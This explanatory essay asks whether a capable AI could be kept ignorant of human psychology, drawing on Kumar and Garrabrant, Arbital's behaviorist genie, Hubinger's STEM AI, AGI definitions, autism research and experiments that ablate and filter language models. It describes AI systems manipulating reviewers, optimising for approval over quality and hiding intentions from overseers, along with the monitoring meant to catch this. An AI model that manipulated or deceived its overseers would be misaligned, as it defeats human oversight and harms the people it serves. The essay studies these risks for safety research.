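# Could a human-level AI be kept ignorant of human psychology, and what would that cost?

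## What would it mean to keep an AI ignorant of human psychology, and why propose it?

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed building highly capable systems that know little or nothing about human minds. Such a system might prove theorems or work out how a protein folds without knowing what flatters or frightens people. Its makers would hope that this ignorance kept it from deceiving or manipulating people very well. The proposal covers human-level AI (also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI), which matches people across most intellectual work, and whatever comes after it. Opponents doubt that such a capable system could stay so ignorant, or that it would be of much use if it did.

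A *human model* is any representation inside an AI system that predicts what people believe, want, approve of or will do. Even a network that has only learned to predict whether a reviewer will press "yes" or "no" contains one. *Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. Someone who watches a colleague search the wrong drawer, and understands that she believes the keys are in it, is using theory of mind. A model that forecasts ticket sales is also a human model, but it attributes no beliefs to anyone. *Human data* means the text, video, demonstrations, ratings and other records that people produce and developers use in training.

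In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make the sharpest case for keeping an AI ignorant of human psychology. Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Their running example is a new city that asks an AI to design its mass transit system.

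### Four different restrictions

The transit example helps to separate four restrictions that are easy to confuse.

Developers might train the system without human data. They would supply street maps, gradients and vehicle specifications, and withhold newspapers, complaints and footage of people waiting for buses. Some information about people would still get in, because a table of where passengers travel is a record of what people want. The restriction also applies only during training, so a system that starts work ignorant of people can still learn about them from its users and tasks if it is able to learn.

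Making an AI incapable of understanding people is a stronger demand than keeping it from having information about minds. An incapable system could read a thousand letters from passengers and still form no idea of the people who wrote them. It is unclear what developers would have to remove to get this result, because the ability to predict people may just be a general ability to predict, applied to people.

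A compromise lets the system model people, but only with models from an approved class. For example, it might model passengers as arriving on a platform at a certain rate and each walking at a fixed speed, but never as being late for work or annoyed, so it would have almost no theory of mind.

Developers could also leave the system's knowledge alone and change its incentives. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt propose a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They start from a causal diagram of how actions can lead to reward. Developers mark part of the world as delicate, such as the opinions of a city's residents, and train the system only on reward that its actions earn through paths that avoid that part. An AI transit designer trained this way could know that a scare story about buses would win votes for a tram, but it would gain nothing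 by spreading one. If the developers leave a path out of their diagram, however, the incentive to manipulate residents can return, and the system already has the knowledge to act on it.

Only the first three of these keep a system ignorant in any sense, and the proposals that alignment researchers have made mix them.

### From sealed worlds to STEM AI

The idea that an AI's makers should withhold information about themselves predates the current dispute. The philosopher David Chalmers's "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010) considered confining an advanced AI to a simulated world, and noted that a properly sealed world must keep information from leaking in as well as keep the system from getting out. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists *stunting*, or limiting a system's intellectual faculties or its access to information, as a method of control. Both writers treated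 limiting information as one precaution among several.

The idea became a design in its own right on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that hosted much early writing on alignment. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that understands material objects and technology extremely well but may model minds only with an approved class of models. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited commands from its user. "Behaviorist" refers to B. F. Skinner and other psychologists of his time who thought it unscientific to discuss the inner details of mental life. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* singles out three subtypes of command-following AI, which are behaviorist genies, oracles that only answer questions, and systems that hardly modify themselves and use algorithms their makers know.

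The name and definition both changed over time. According to the page's revision history on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, the first name was "Butlerian genie", after the scripture in Frank Herbert's *Dune* that forbids machines in the likeness of a human mind. The next was "mindblind genie". Early versions of the definition stop the AI from modelling minds "beyond some point", which limits how much it can model them. The later wording permits certain kinds of model and forbids the rest. This change matters in practice because an engineer can at least try to list the permitted models, while nobody has a unit for how much a system understands people.

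Arbital sketches two ways to build one. In the first design the AI may rewrite its own code, and it contains machinery that notices when an ordinary modelling problem is about to become a problem of modelling a mind, and sends that problem to the approved models. This takes a daunting set of parts:

- A *nonperson predicate*, a test that certifies of a computation that it is not a person. It must cover every hypothesis the AI might entertain, resist loopholes, and still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to get its work done. (A test that rejects everything is perfectly safe and leaves the AI unable to think.) The AI needs a test of the same strength for its own subprograms and for every change it might make to itself.
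- A class of human models that are clearly not sapient, meaning that no model in it is a thinking being in its own right, together with a reliable way to tell every time the AI is trying to model a human. This includes occasions when it models something that people have partly affected, which on an inhabited planet covers a great deal. The programmers might be an exception: the AI could have a better model of some of their intentions, though still one too poor to manipulate them with.
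- A way to notice attempts to model distant civilisations. The worry here is about an AI that reasons in detail about hostile superintelligences elsewhere.
- Some way to make all these exclusions survive when the AI reflects on itself and revises its own code.

The second design avoids most of this list. Developers know every algorithm in the system, the system does not improve itself, and they shape its abilities so that it has little skill with people. Human monitors must approve each new subject before the system may think about it, and they never approve "strategies for manipulating programmers". The monitors have to stay vigilant. In Arbital's example, the system tries to open a new human-modelling domain once a second, so a person would have to check 86,400 cases a day.

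Arbital calls the restriction "very severe" and notes that a behaviorist genie would still require solving most of the other problems of building a safe command-following AI, including *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction from its makers. But it also considers the idea one of fairly few candidates for a limit that makes an AI safer to build while leaving it able to do something important.

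Kumar and Garrabrant were responding to the state of alignment research in 2019, when most practical proposals relied on human models. In iterated amplification, debate, recursive reward modelling and value learning, the system learns what to do from human judgements or behaviour. Research on systems without human models was mostly theoretical. Kumar and Garrabrant called for engineering work on safe systems of this kind, and suggested that research could also make human models less likely to appear by default. For example, an AI that develops in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to acquire them than one that learns from human text and video. They thought developers should decide early in a project whether human modelling is a good idea, and then either do it very well or not at all.

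A year later, Evan Hubinger described the best-known concrete version, *STEM AI*, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it is not reasoning about anything outside those problems. Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant for the motive, which is that a model without complex models of human behaviour should be much less able to trick people.

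STEM AI combines restricted training data with continuous inspection, and Hubinger explains why restricting the data would not be enough. He thinks that the best possible STEM AI, in the limit of training, would probably have goals that conflict with people's, because some intermediate aims are useful for almost any goal. The design therefore relies on the model never considering the world outside its sandbox. Even a model that never does so could create other models that do. To address this, Hubinger suggests that developers could either prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or ensure that any such search is *myopic*, meaning that it ignores the later consequences of its outputs. He suggests that the absence of human models should help with either approach, since a system that models agents is more likely to become agent-like itself.

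### The audit argument

Suppose the AI has drawn up its transit plan. Engineers have tested the AI in a sandbox on data for a made-up city, then on data for an even more unusual one, to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions. The plans look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Should the real city build what the AI proposes?

Kumar and Garrabrant think people's approval of a plan is weaker evidence of its quality if the system that produced it had a human model. They distinguish people's actual preferences, meaning what people would want on reflection, from the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as approving a plan after an afternoon with it. In their account, a human model captures the evaluation procedure, so a system that has one can aim at approval. Where approval and quality differ, it may produce plans that suit the reviewers better than the people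 the plans are meant to serve. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less accurate once someone optimises for it. They compare it to an exam in which a student has studied past papers instead of the material, so her score shows how well she passes tests rather than how well she knows the subject.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Let *g* be the share of candidate designs that are good, *a* the chance that a good design looks good to reviewers, and *b* the chance that a bad one does. Then, by Bayes' rule,

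P(good | looks good) = *ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*).

Suppose 10% of designs are good, and 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones look good to reviewers. Out of 1,000 designs, 90 good ones and 90 bad ones pass review, so half of the designs that pass are good. If the system then learns what pleases reviewers, so that 60% of bad designs look good, 540 bad designs pass along with the 90 good ones. Only about 14% of the designs that pass are now good, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. If 90% of bad designs looked good, the reviewers' approval would carry no information, and the share would fall to the original 10%.

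The calculation changes only *b*, which favours the argument. A system that understands passengers might also design better transit for them. In the invented case, the share of good designs would have to rise from 10% to 40% to bring the figure back to one half. Kumar and Garrabrant would expect that understanding to improve mostly how good the designs look, because a design that merely looks good is easier to produce than one that is good, and because the engineers judge the sandbox results by eye and have no independent measure of what people want. That is plausible for a transit plan but less so where appearances are hard to fake, as with a proof that must pass a mechanical checker.

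Kumar and Garrabrant make this point using *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They write that human modelling increases the mutual information between the system's outputs and the reviewers' judgement, which makes the audit less independent. Taken literally, this is too broad, because good designs and competent reviewers' judgements share information anyway, since the reviewers are responding to quality. The argument requires only the dependence that remains once quality is held fixed, which appears in the invented numbers as the rise in *b*.

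Ignorance does not make an audit fully independent either, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge. When engineers see a flawed plan, they reject it, debug the system and try again, keeping the changes that lead to approval. The project as a whole therefore drifts towards plans that fool them. If each attempt were instead a fresh draw from the same pool, a design that finally passed would still be good half the time. Kumar and Garrabrant regard the pressure from debugging as weaker than the pressure from a system with a human model, because debugging acts once per round, while such a system can optimise against the reviewers throughout its search.

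One critic of the essay objected that transit is an easy example because its quality can be measured by things like reliability and travel time, without reference to anyone's opinion. Human values in general have no such measures, and "actual preferences" are a theoretical construct that somebody has to model before anyone can compare a plan with them. The objection limits the audit argument to tasks where quality has a meaning apart from what people think of it, which are roughly the tasks that Hubinger reserves for STEM AI.

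### When something goes wrong

The remaining reasons concern what happens when something goes wrong. Kumar and Garrabrant consider all the systems that engineers might build by mistake while aiming for a particular design. The first human-level AI may well be one of these systems, so it would be good if all of them were safe. A bug changes how a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, in ways nobody chose. If the systems know a great deal about what people value, some of them will act on that knowledge perversely.

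Their toy example is a sign error. A system that accidentally maximises the wrong quantity without limit is bad in any case, but it seems better for the quantity to concern puzzles than people, because the exact opposite of what people want is worse than unsolved puzzles. OpenAI had a small version of this problem in 2019, while using human ratings to train GPT-2, an early language model. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. Ordinarily that would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty term, so the model kept writing natural language while being trained to get the lowest possible ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and only found out after training had finished. Nobody was harmed, but the case shows how training a model on what people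 want can also give it the information it needs to produce the opposite.

The danger most people think of first is manipulation, which means changing what a person believes or does by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant group it with breaking into secure systems and hiding intentions from overseers. A system with a good psychological model can do all of these more easily, because it can infer which mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to what it does. Another danger is that if an AI cares about human values and others can communicate with it, they can extract concessions by threatening what it cares about, though a critic replied that any actor with goals faces this problem, whether or not it has a bug.

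Two more reasons rest on a different premise, that a system that models people closely may end up running something like a person. The first is what Bostrom calls *mind crime*, the mistreatment of beings inside a computation. If a simulated person can suffer, an AI that simulates thousands of people to forecast their reactions may do harm before it acts on the outside world. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about *unexpected agents*. To predict someone who chooses actions for their consequences, a system may have to search through a space of possible reasoners, and it may find one with aims of its own. They think human modelling raises this risk only slightly.

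Training that removes the incentive to influence people does nothing to prevent mind crime, because the system can still simulate a person at any level of detail. Limiting the system to approved models, as in a behaviorist genie, addresses the problem directly, provided someone can tell which models are safe to approve. A ban on human data would reduce the danger for as long as the system stayed ignorant of human psychology.

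### Where to draw the line

The essay's sentence "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space" drew the sharpest objection. One critic gave the example of a data scientist at a police department who trains a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The model predicts something about human behaviour, but nobody would call it close to a machine that plans the perfect crime. The example is a good objection to the sentence as written, because closeness between designs means little unless someone specifies what the distance measures.

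By 2021 Garrabrant was measuring the distance between modeling people and manipulating them by how easily an overseer can tell the two apart, rather than by the chance that a system doing the first will slide into the second. This gave him a reason for the proposal that he considered stronger than anything in the essay. He could imagine that, after twenty years of hard work on transparency, researchers would be able to distinguish a system thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics from one thinking about people. He had no hope that they would learn to distinguish a system thinking about people in order to manipulate them from one thinking about people in order to help. If that is right, overseers might be able to enforce a rule against all thought about people, but not a rule against only manipulative thought. The police regression is not a counterexample to this version of the argument,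 because anyone can read its few coefficients.

Garrabrant had a rough idea of how enforcement might work. To stop a credit-scoring network from using race, engineers can test whether an applicant's race can be recovered from the network's last layer, then train the network until it can't. He wanted a similar but much better method for "thinking about humans". He admitted that the concept it would test for does not exist yet, and that plain mutual information would not work. He was also unsure whether to prohibit reasoning about agents in general, which doesn't refer to humans but may be most of what an AI needs to scheme.

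Keeping a system ignorant of human psychology limits how people can oversee it. People who judge only a system's results, such as whether a proof is valid, can keep most information about themselves out of the training signal. People who judge its reasoning step by step reveal much more, because the system can learn about them from what they reward. A project that wants ignorance must therefore give up much of its step-by-step human feedback and let the system discover how to reason by something closer to blind search. The resulting reasoning may be alien and hard to follow. Garrabrant accepted this as a different safety problem and did not claim to know which of the two was worse. He gave moderate probability to the claim that systems without human models are significantly easier to align, and a small but not negligible probability to the claim that such systems could do enough to matter.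 He thought this was enough to justify the research.

Paul Christiano, the researcher behind iterated amplification, had made a more basic objection in a comment on the Arbital page. He found it hard to imagine that developers could more or less solve the control of AI and still run into trouble if the system began to think about people. He called that "a super scary bug" and expected its underlying cause to do harm one way or another. He also doubted that anyone would accept so large a loss of capability.

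This objection seems right against relying on ignorance alone, which neither Arbital nor Hubinger proposes. It is weaker against using ignorance as a second barrier. One reader of the 2019 essay worked through a simple case. Suppose a system has three safety measures, each holds in 60% of accidents, and any one is enough to prevent disaster. If the measures fail independently, all three fail in 6.4% of accidents (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and the system stays safe in about 94%. If they always fail together, it stays safe in 60%, and the second and third measures add nothing. Christiano's worry can be restated as a doubt that ignorance would fail independently of the other measures. A system whose goals conflict with those of its makers has a reason to learn about its makers, so the conflict that makes ignorance necessary would also tend to end that ignorance.

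## Does general intelligence include the ability to understand people?

An AI that knows nothing about human psychology is worth arguing about only if it can also be very capable, and some readers of Kumar and Garrabrant's essay doubted that it could. Tobias Baumann, whose *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* discusses how an AI might deflect threats, asked whether Kumar and Garrabrant meant a system that knew too little about minds to threaten anyone effectively. He was not sure how such a system could meaningfully have "human-level general intelligence" and yet be "completely inept in this regard".

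Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that people didn't have to call such a system an AGI, since what mattered was what it could do. He used "AGI" to mean a system that does the right kind of reasoning to match people in any domain, and enough of it to compete with them in fields like software engineering and theoretical physics, even if it doesn't match them in every domain. He thought the first developers should build in the least capability that would help prevent an AI catastrophe in the near future, and should keep their systems away from risky subjects that this task didn't require. Baumann answered that constraining early systems this way was "very plausible, perhaps even obvious" as a strategy, but that it was unclear how feasible it would be.

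They could agree so quickly because part of the dispute was about the meaning of "human-level". If a system must understand people to count as human-level, supporters of keeping an AI ignorant of psychology can call their system something else and build it anyway. But they do need it to be possible for a system to be good enough at physics to be worth building and still be bad at understanding people. Published definitions can't establish whether this is possible, though they do show what researchers thought general intelligence consisted of when they had to write it down.

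### What the definitions include

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) has no people in it. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they write it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent, and μ ranges over every environment a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one whose program is 100 bits longer than another's counts for about 10⁻³⁰ as much. A program that directly specifies a human being would be very long, so an agent that fails wherever it has to predict a person probably loses very little of its score. Nobody can calculate the exact loss, because no general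 procedure finds K. The loss could also be larger, because a short program might set up simple physical laws under which people eventually evolve.

Other definitions refer to work. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If "most" means more than half, a system could fail to outperform humans at nearly half of that work and still qualify. The definition therefore excludes a system ignorant of human psychology only if at least half of that work requires understanding people.

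*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by depth and breadth. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They suggest that tests of breadth should cover social intelligence, but they don't assign it a weight. Because the definition requires this performance on only "most" tasks, a system that is poor with people could still qualify.

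*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does attach weights. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores it with tasks adapted from the tests that psychologists give to people. The framework comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people large batteries of tests and studying which scores rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning beneath it, and more than 80 narrow abilities beneath those. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities, which includes smell and reaction time but no social ability.

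Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the six physical and sensory abilities and derive ten domains from the rest, each worth 10% of the total score. Theory of mind is worth 2% of the total, as part of "on-the-spot reasoning", and social science, which includes psychology, is worth another 2%, as part of general knowledge. A system with no theory of mind but full marks on everything else would score 98%, and one that also knew no social science would score 96%. Theory of mind has the same weight as keeping a musical beat and judging simple patterns in music combined.

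Those figures overstate how well the ignorant system would do, because other tasks also require some knowledge of people. One history question is about the goals of the civil rights movement, and one fluency task is to suggest ways to get a reluctant child to go to school. If the system scored zero on history and culture (2% each), and on reading comprehension, writing, and memory for stories and events (3% each), it would still score 83%. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied the test, GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for theory of mind and social science and zero for storing long-term memories.

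None of these totals would count as AGI, which requires 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) stresses that a system has to reach parity across the whole profile and cannot make up for a gap with strengths elsewhere. On this definition Baumann is right. But a system that could not hear would fail too, and that does not show that theoretical physics depends on hearing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also separates the psychological theory, which was not written with AI in mind, from the later choices of which tests to adapt and how to weight them. Those choices can vary a good deal. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory for a score of generality and keeps five domains, with half of the score given to sensory and motor ability. None of the five is social, so a system with no social ability could in principle get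 full marks.

Google DeepMind has since given social ability a larger place. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including social cognition, which means interpreting social information and responding appropriately in social situations. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* describes comparing a system with a representative sample of adults on each faculty separately. A system ignorant of people could do very well on the other nine and have an obvious gap in social cognition.

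According to a summary by Enterprise DNA, a data-training company, the taxonomy treats social cognition as a composite ability and eight of the other faculties as foundational. If this division is right, it raises one difficulty for the proposal, because social cognition is hard to leave out of a system that has memory, reasoning, attention and the other component abilities, unless the system lacks information about people.

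### The evidence from autism

For a long time, the best-known evidence that the ability to understand minds can be separate from general intelligence came from research on autistic children. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985), Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith tested 61 children, of whom 20 were autistic, 14 had Down's syndrome, and 27 were typically developing and about four and a half years old. An experimenter acted out a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally put a marble in her basket and left, and while she was away Anne moved it to her own box. When Sally came back, the children were asked where she would look for her marble.

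A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will point to the basket. Of the typically developing children, 23 of 27 did so (85%), as did 12 of the 14 with Down's syndrome (86%), but only 4 of the 20 autistic children did (20%). The other 16 autistic children pointed to where the marble really was. All the children could say where the marble was now and where it had been at the start, so those who failed had not simply lost track of the story. The autistic children also had higher average mental ages than the children with Down's syndrome, on both verbal and non-verbal tests. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith concluded that the difficulty was specific to theory of mind and largely independent of general intellectual level.

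The 16 autistic children who failed the Sally-Anne test were not ignorant of minds, so they are not the example that supporters of an ignorant AI need, even if they seem to show that one mind can reason better than another and understand people worse. They attributed a desire to Sally, since they expected her to want her marble and look for it. They also had a model of how she would act, but it used the marble's real location instead of where she believed it was. Four autistic children passed, so even the original study found only a difference between groups.

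In *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (2019), Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau dispute the stronger claim that grew out of such studies. They argue that several of the classic findings have failed to replicate and that many autistic people pass the tests. Many non-autistic people fail them, including some with language impairments and some deaf children of hearing parents. Scores on different theory-of-mind tests often do not correlate, and they predict everyday social behaviour poorly. Gernsbacher and Yergeau think spoken language ability explains much of the variation in scores, since the tests tend to rely on it heavily.

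If they are right, the gap between the groups in 1985 is poor evidence of a missing faculty. A deaf child whose family does not sign fluently overhears far fewer conversations about what people think and want, so a delay on these tests may reflect missing experience and gives no reason to think the child cannot learn.

Neither side of this dispute offers an example of a person who reasons normally but has no idea that other people have minds. Such an example would be hard to find, because every child in these studies had grown up among people. Any human case would also be limited evidence about machines. People recognise faces far better than they recognise most other objects, probably because evolution equipped them to, and they may have a similar specialised mechanism for reading intentions. If so, an injury could destroy that mechanism and spare the rest of the mind. A machine without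 one would have to use its general abilities to understand people, if it understood them at all, and there might be nothing separate to remove.

### Damaging theory of mind inside a language model

Researchers can alter selected parts of a language model and then repeat the test, which they cannot do with a child. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with 15 open models, nearly all with one to eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

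The test stories resemble the one about Sally. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but does not look inside, and the model has to fill in what Sam expects the bag to contain. In other versions, Sam opens the bag or the label is correct. These versions detect a model that has only learned to repeat the label.

Wu and colleagues looked for the parameters that matter most for such stories by estimating how much the model's error on the stories would grow if each parameter changed slightly. They used the squared gradients of the error, which approximate its curvature, and selected the most sensitive parameters in each weight matrix. Altering all of these made the model much worse at ordinary text, so they dropped the ones that were also highly sensitive on a large sample of web text. They set the rest to the average value of the unselected parameters in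 the same matrix. Altering as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with eight billion, was enough to change its scores.

The table gives results for six of the models. The theory-of-mind score is the average percentage correct over eight kinds of story. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Theory of mind, before | Theory of mind, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
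|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.88 | 43.44 | 6.85 | 8.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.88 | 47.88 | 7.22 | 8.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.56 | 50.94 | 6.25 | 6.44 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 60.81 | 51.69 | 8.30 | 8.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 38.25 | 38.13 | 7.46 | 8.20 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.81 | 63.44 | 7.77 | 7.67 |

The theory-of-mind score fell by 6 to 23 points in 13 of the 14 models that encode word order with a method called rotary position embedding, and barely moved in the other. Random changes had no such effect. The drops probably overstate the effect a little, because Wu and colleagues tried about 25 sizes of the selected set for each model and reported the one that lowered the score most.

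The alterations Wu and colleagues made impaired more than theory of mind, even though perplexity changed only slightly. The altered models became worse at repeating a passage, especially a long one. Most also did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with some of the largest drops in subjects such as business ethics. These results rule out the possibility that the researchers had found a compact theory-of-mind module and switched it off.

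Wu and colleagues trace both kinds of damage to the way these models keep track of position. A model computes a "query" for each token (a word or piece of a word) and compares it with a "key" for every earlier token. The better the match, the more attention the earlier token gets. Rotary position embedding rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position, so the match also depends on the distance between tokens. Some features rotate quickly from one token to the next and others slowly, and the strongest activity is concentrated at a few of the slower rates. The sensitive parameters were at the same rates, and those with the largest effect were in the matrices that produce queries and keys.

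Changing them upsets what researchers call an *attention sink*. A model often directs its spare attention to the first token of a text, where it does little harm. In one layer, more than 30% of these sinks shifted. Where sinks shifted, the angle between the queries and the first token's key widened from about 66.5 to 69.2 degrees, and the vectors became slightly shorter. Multiplying the reported figures together gives a match about a fifth weaker than before. The spare attention then goes to other tokens and distorts what the model takes from the text. When the researchers fed a Llama model the opening of *The Waste Land*, part of the model that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas instead.

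To work out what Sam believes, a model has to keep track of which word was on the label, which was in the bag, and whether Sam looked. Copying a sentence requires the same ability. The individual scores fit a loss of this ability better than the loss of a special skill with minds. After the change, Llama 3 8B Instruct's score rose from 87.5% to 96% on the stories in which Sam is wrong about the bag, but fell from 41% to 17% on those in which Sam has looked inside. It could apparently still attribute a false belief, but now did so even to someone who had seen the popcorn. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct showed a similar pattern, and its score on the false-belief version rose from 18.5% to 54.5%.

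So theory of mind in these models depends on machinery that they also use for reading in general, but the two may still be separable. Someone who goes blind can no longer read print or recognise faces, because both depend on the eyes, but certain brain injuries destroy face recognition and leave reading intact. Damage to a shared input is therefore weak evidence about whether later stages are separate. Wu and colleagues also tried to spare the parameters that help predict web text, but not those needed for copying or exam performance. A method designed to protect those abilities might find a different set of parameters for theory of mind.

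Jamba's results are a more direct reason for caution. The model does not use rotary position embedding, yet it scored about as well on the stories as the better Llama models. Wu and colleagues found no set of parameters that seriously damaged its theory of mind when altered. A model can evidently have this ability without the mechanism they identified. The study is also a poor guide to models trained without human text, because all 15 models had already learned from such text before the experiment began.

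### What the tests measure

The uneven scores also bear on a dispute over whether such stories measure theory of mind. Michal Kosinski, whose stories Wu and colleagues used, found in 2024 that large language models could solve many of them, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Tomer Ullman had responded to an early version of this work in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one version, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label no longer matters. The model he tested often still answered as if Sam knew only what the label said.

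Newer models no longer make many of these mistakes, and the dispute is now about what passing the tests shows. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate theory of mind with a can of Pringles that has mouldy crisps inside. Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the question is whether she is likely to know about the mould. The example is in the style of SimpleToM, a test published by Yuling Gu and colleagues in 2024, in which models must also predict whether Mary will pay for the can or report it, and judge whether paying was reasonable. Many of the models they tested answered correctly that Mary was unaware of the mould, but often failed to predict that she would pay. A system that can only infer what someone knows has part of the ability to understand people, arguably the part that matters less for dealing with them.

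In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025), Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguish "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that agent. They found that models good at predicting could be poor at adapting, even with very simple partners. In 2026 Google named social cognition as one of five abilities for which good tests are scarcest, and opened a competition to design some. This scarcity gives some reason to doubt the full marks that GPT-5 had received a few months earlier.

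For someone trying to build an ignorant system, the weakness of the tests matters more than whether a model that passes them really understands minds, because a system can aim at a reviewer's approval without any notion of belief. Researchers designed the tests to detect an ability, and worried mainly about systems that pass without having it. Developers who want ignorance must also worry about systems that fail despite having the ability. A system might fail the story about Sam because it loses track of who opened the bag, and still predict very accurately which of its answers an engineer will approve.

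### Being unable to learn about people

Baumann's phrase "completely inept" could describe either a system that has not learned something or one that cannot learn it, and the difference matters when judging general intelligence. An adult who has never seen a chessboard is no less intelligent for it. But if she still could not follow the rules after a year of patient lessons, we would start to question her general intelligence.

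Under Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition of intelligence, an agent can be ignorant of psychology and still be able to learn it. The best possible agent by their measure starts with no knowledge of people, only a preference for simple explanations, and learns how its environment works from what happens to it. Placed among people, it would learn to predict them to the extent that its observations allowed and its rewards made this useful.

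Definitions of general intelligence based on human abilities also include learning. Hendrycks and colleagues give 10% of the total score to storing new information from experience and another 4% to induction, which means discovering the rules behind what one observes. Morris and colleagues want a general system to be able to learn new skills, and learning is one of the ten faculties in Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy. The hypothetical system that scores 98% because it lacks theory of mind would have full marks for the abilities it needs to acquire one. To keep it from doing so, some barrier would have to stop it from learning about people without affecting its other learning. Garrabrant's idea of training thoughts about humans out of a network would provide such a barrier if someone could specify precisely which thoughts to remove.

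Bensinger's use of the term seems defensible, because a system can be capable of the reasoning any domain requires and still know nothing about human psychology. Baumann's doubt is much stronger against a system that could never learn about people, because a learner that is general except for this one permanent inability is hard to describe and even harder to build. The more general a system is, the more its ignorance depends on what people let it see during training and after deployment.

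## Can knowledge of human psychology be left out of training?

Developers have the most control over what a language model sees during *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. *Data filtering* means removing chosen text from that collection before training starts. Most leading developers filter out some text for safety reasons, but they publish few details about what they remove or how well the filtering works. The best public evidence comes from experiments that filtered out text about medicine and weapons-related biology, which are much narrower subjects than psychology.

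### Filtering out medicine

A filtering experiment divides knowledge into a *forget domain*, which the model should not learn, and a *retain domain*, which it should. Researchers label a sample of text, usually with the help of another AI model, and train a small classifier to label the rest. They remove the documents or individual tokens that the classifier flags and train a model on what is left. Then they test this model on both domains and compare it with one trained on all the text.

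Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep language models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of neighbouring subjects, especially biology. To label medical tokens, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe, such as "references to health and medical information". A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of about 600 medical features, or if it activated one and stood next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule extends the label from "catheter" to "insert the catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole collection. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, which determine whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security.

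Labelling individual tokens matters because medical text is scattered. About 77% of the documents contained some medical tokens. A classifier for whole documents flagged 18% of all documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical sentences in documents about other things.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. In *masking*, the model reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. In *removal*, a placeholder takes their place, so the model never sees them. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as a slowdown:

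slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

For the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Compute in these runs grows roughly with the square of model size, so after token removal the model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 22 million parameters would, and after document filtering about as well as one with 330 million. With both methods, the slowdown was greater for larger models.

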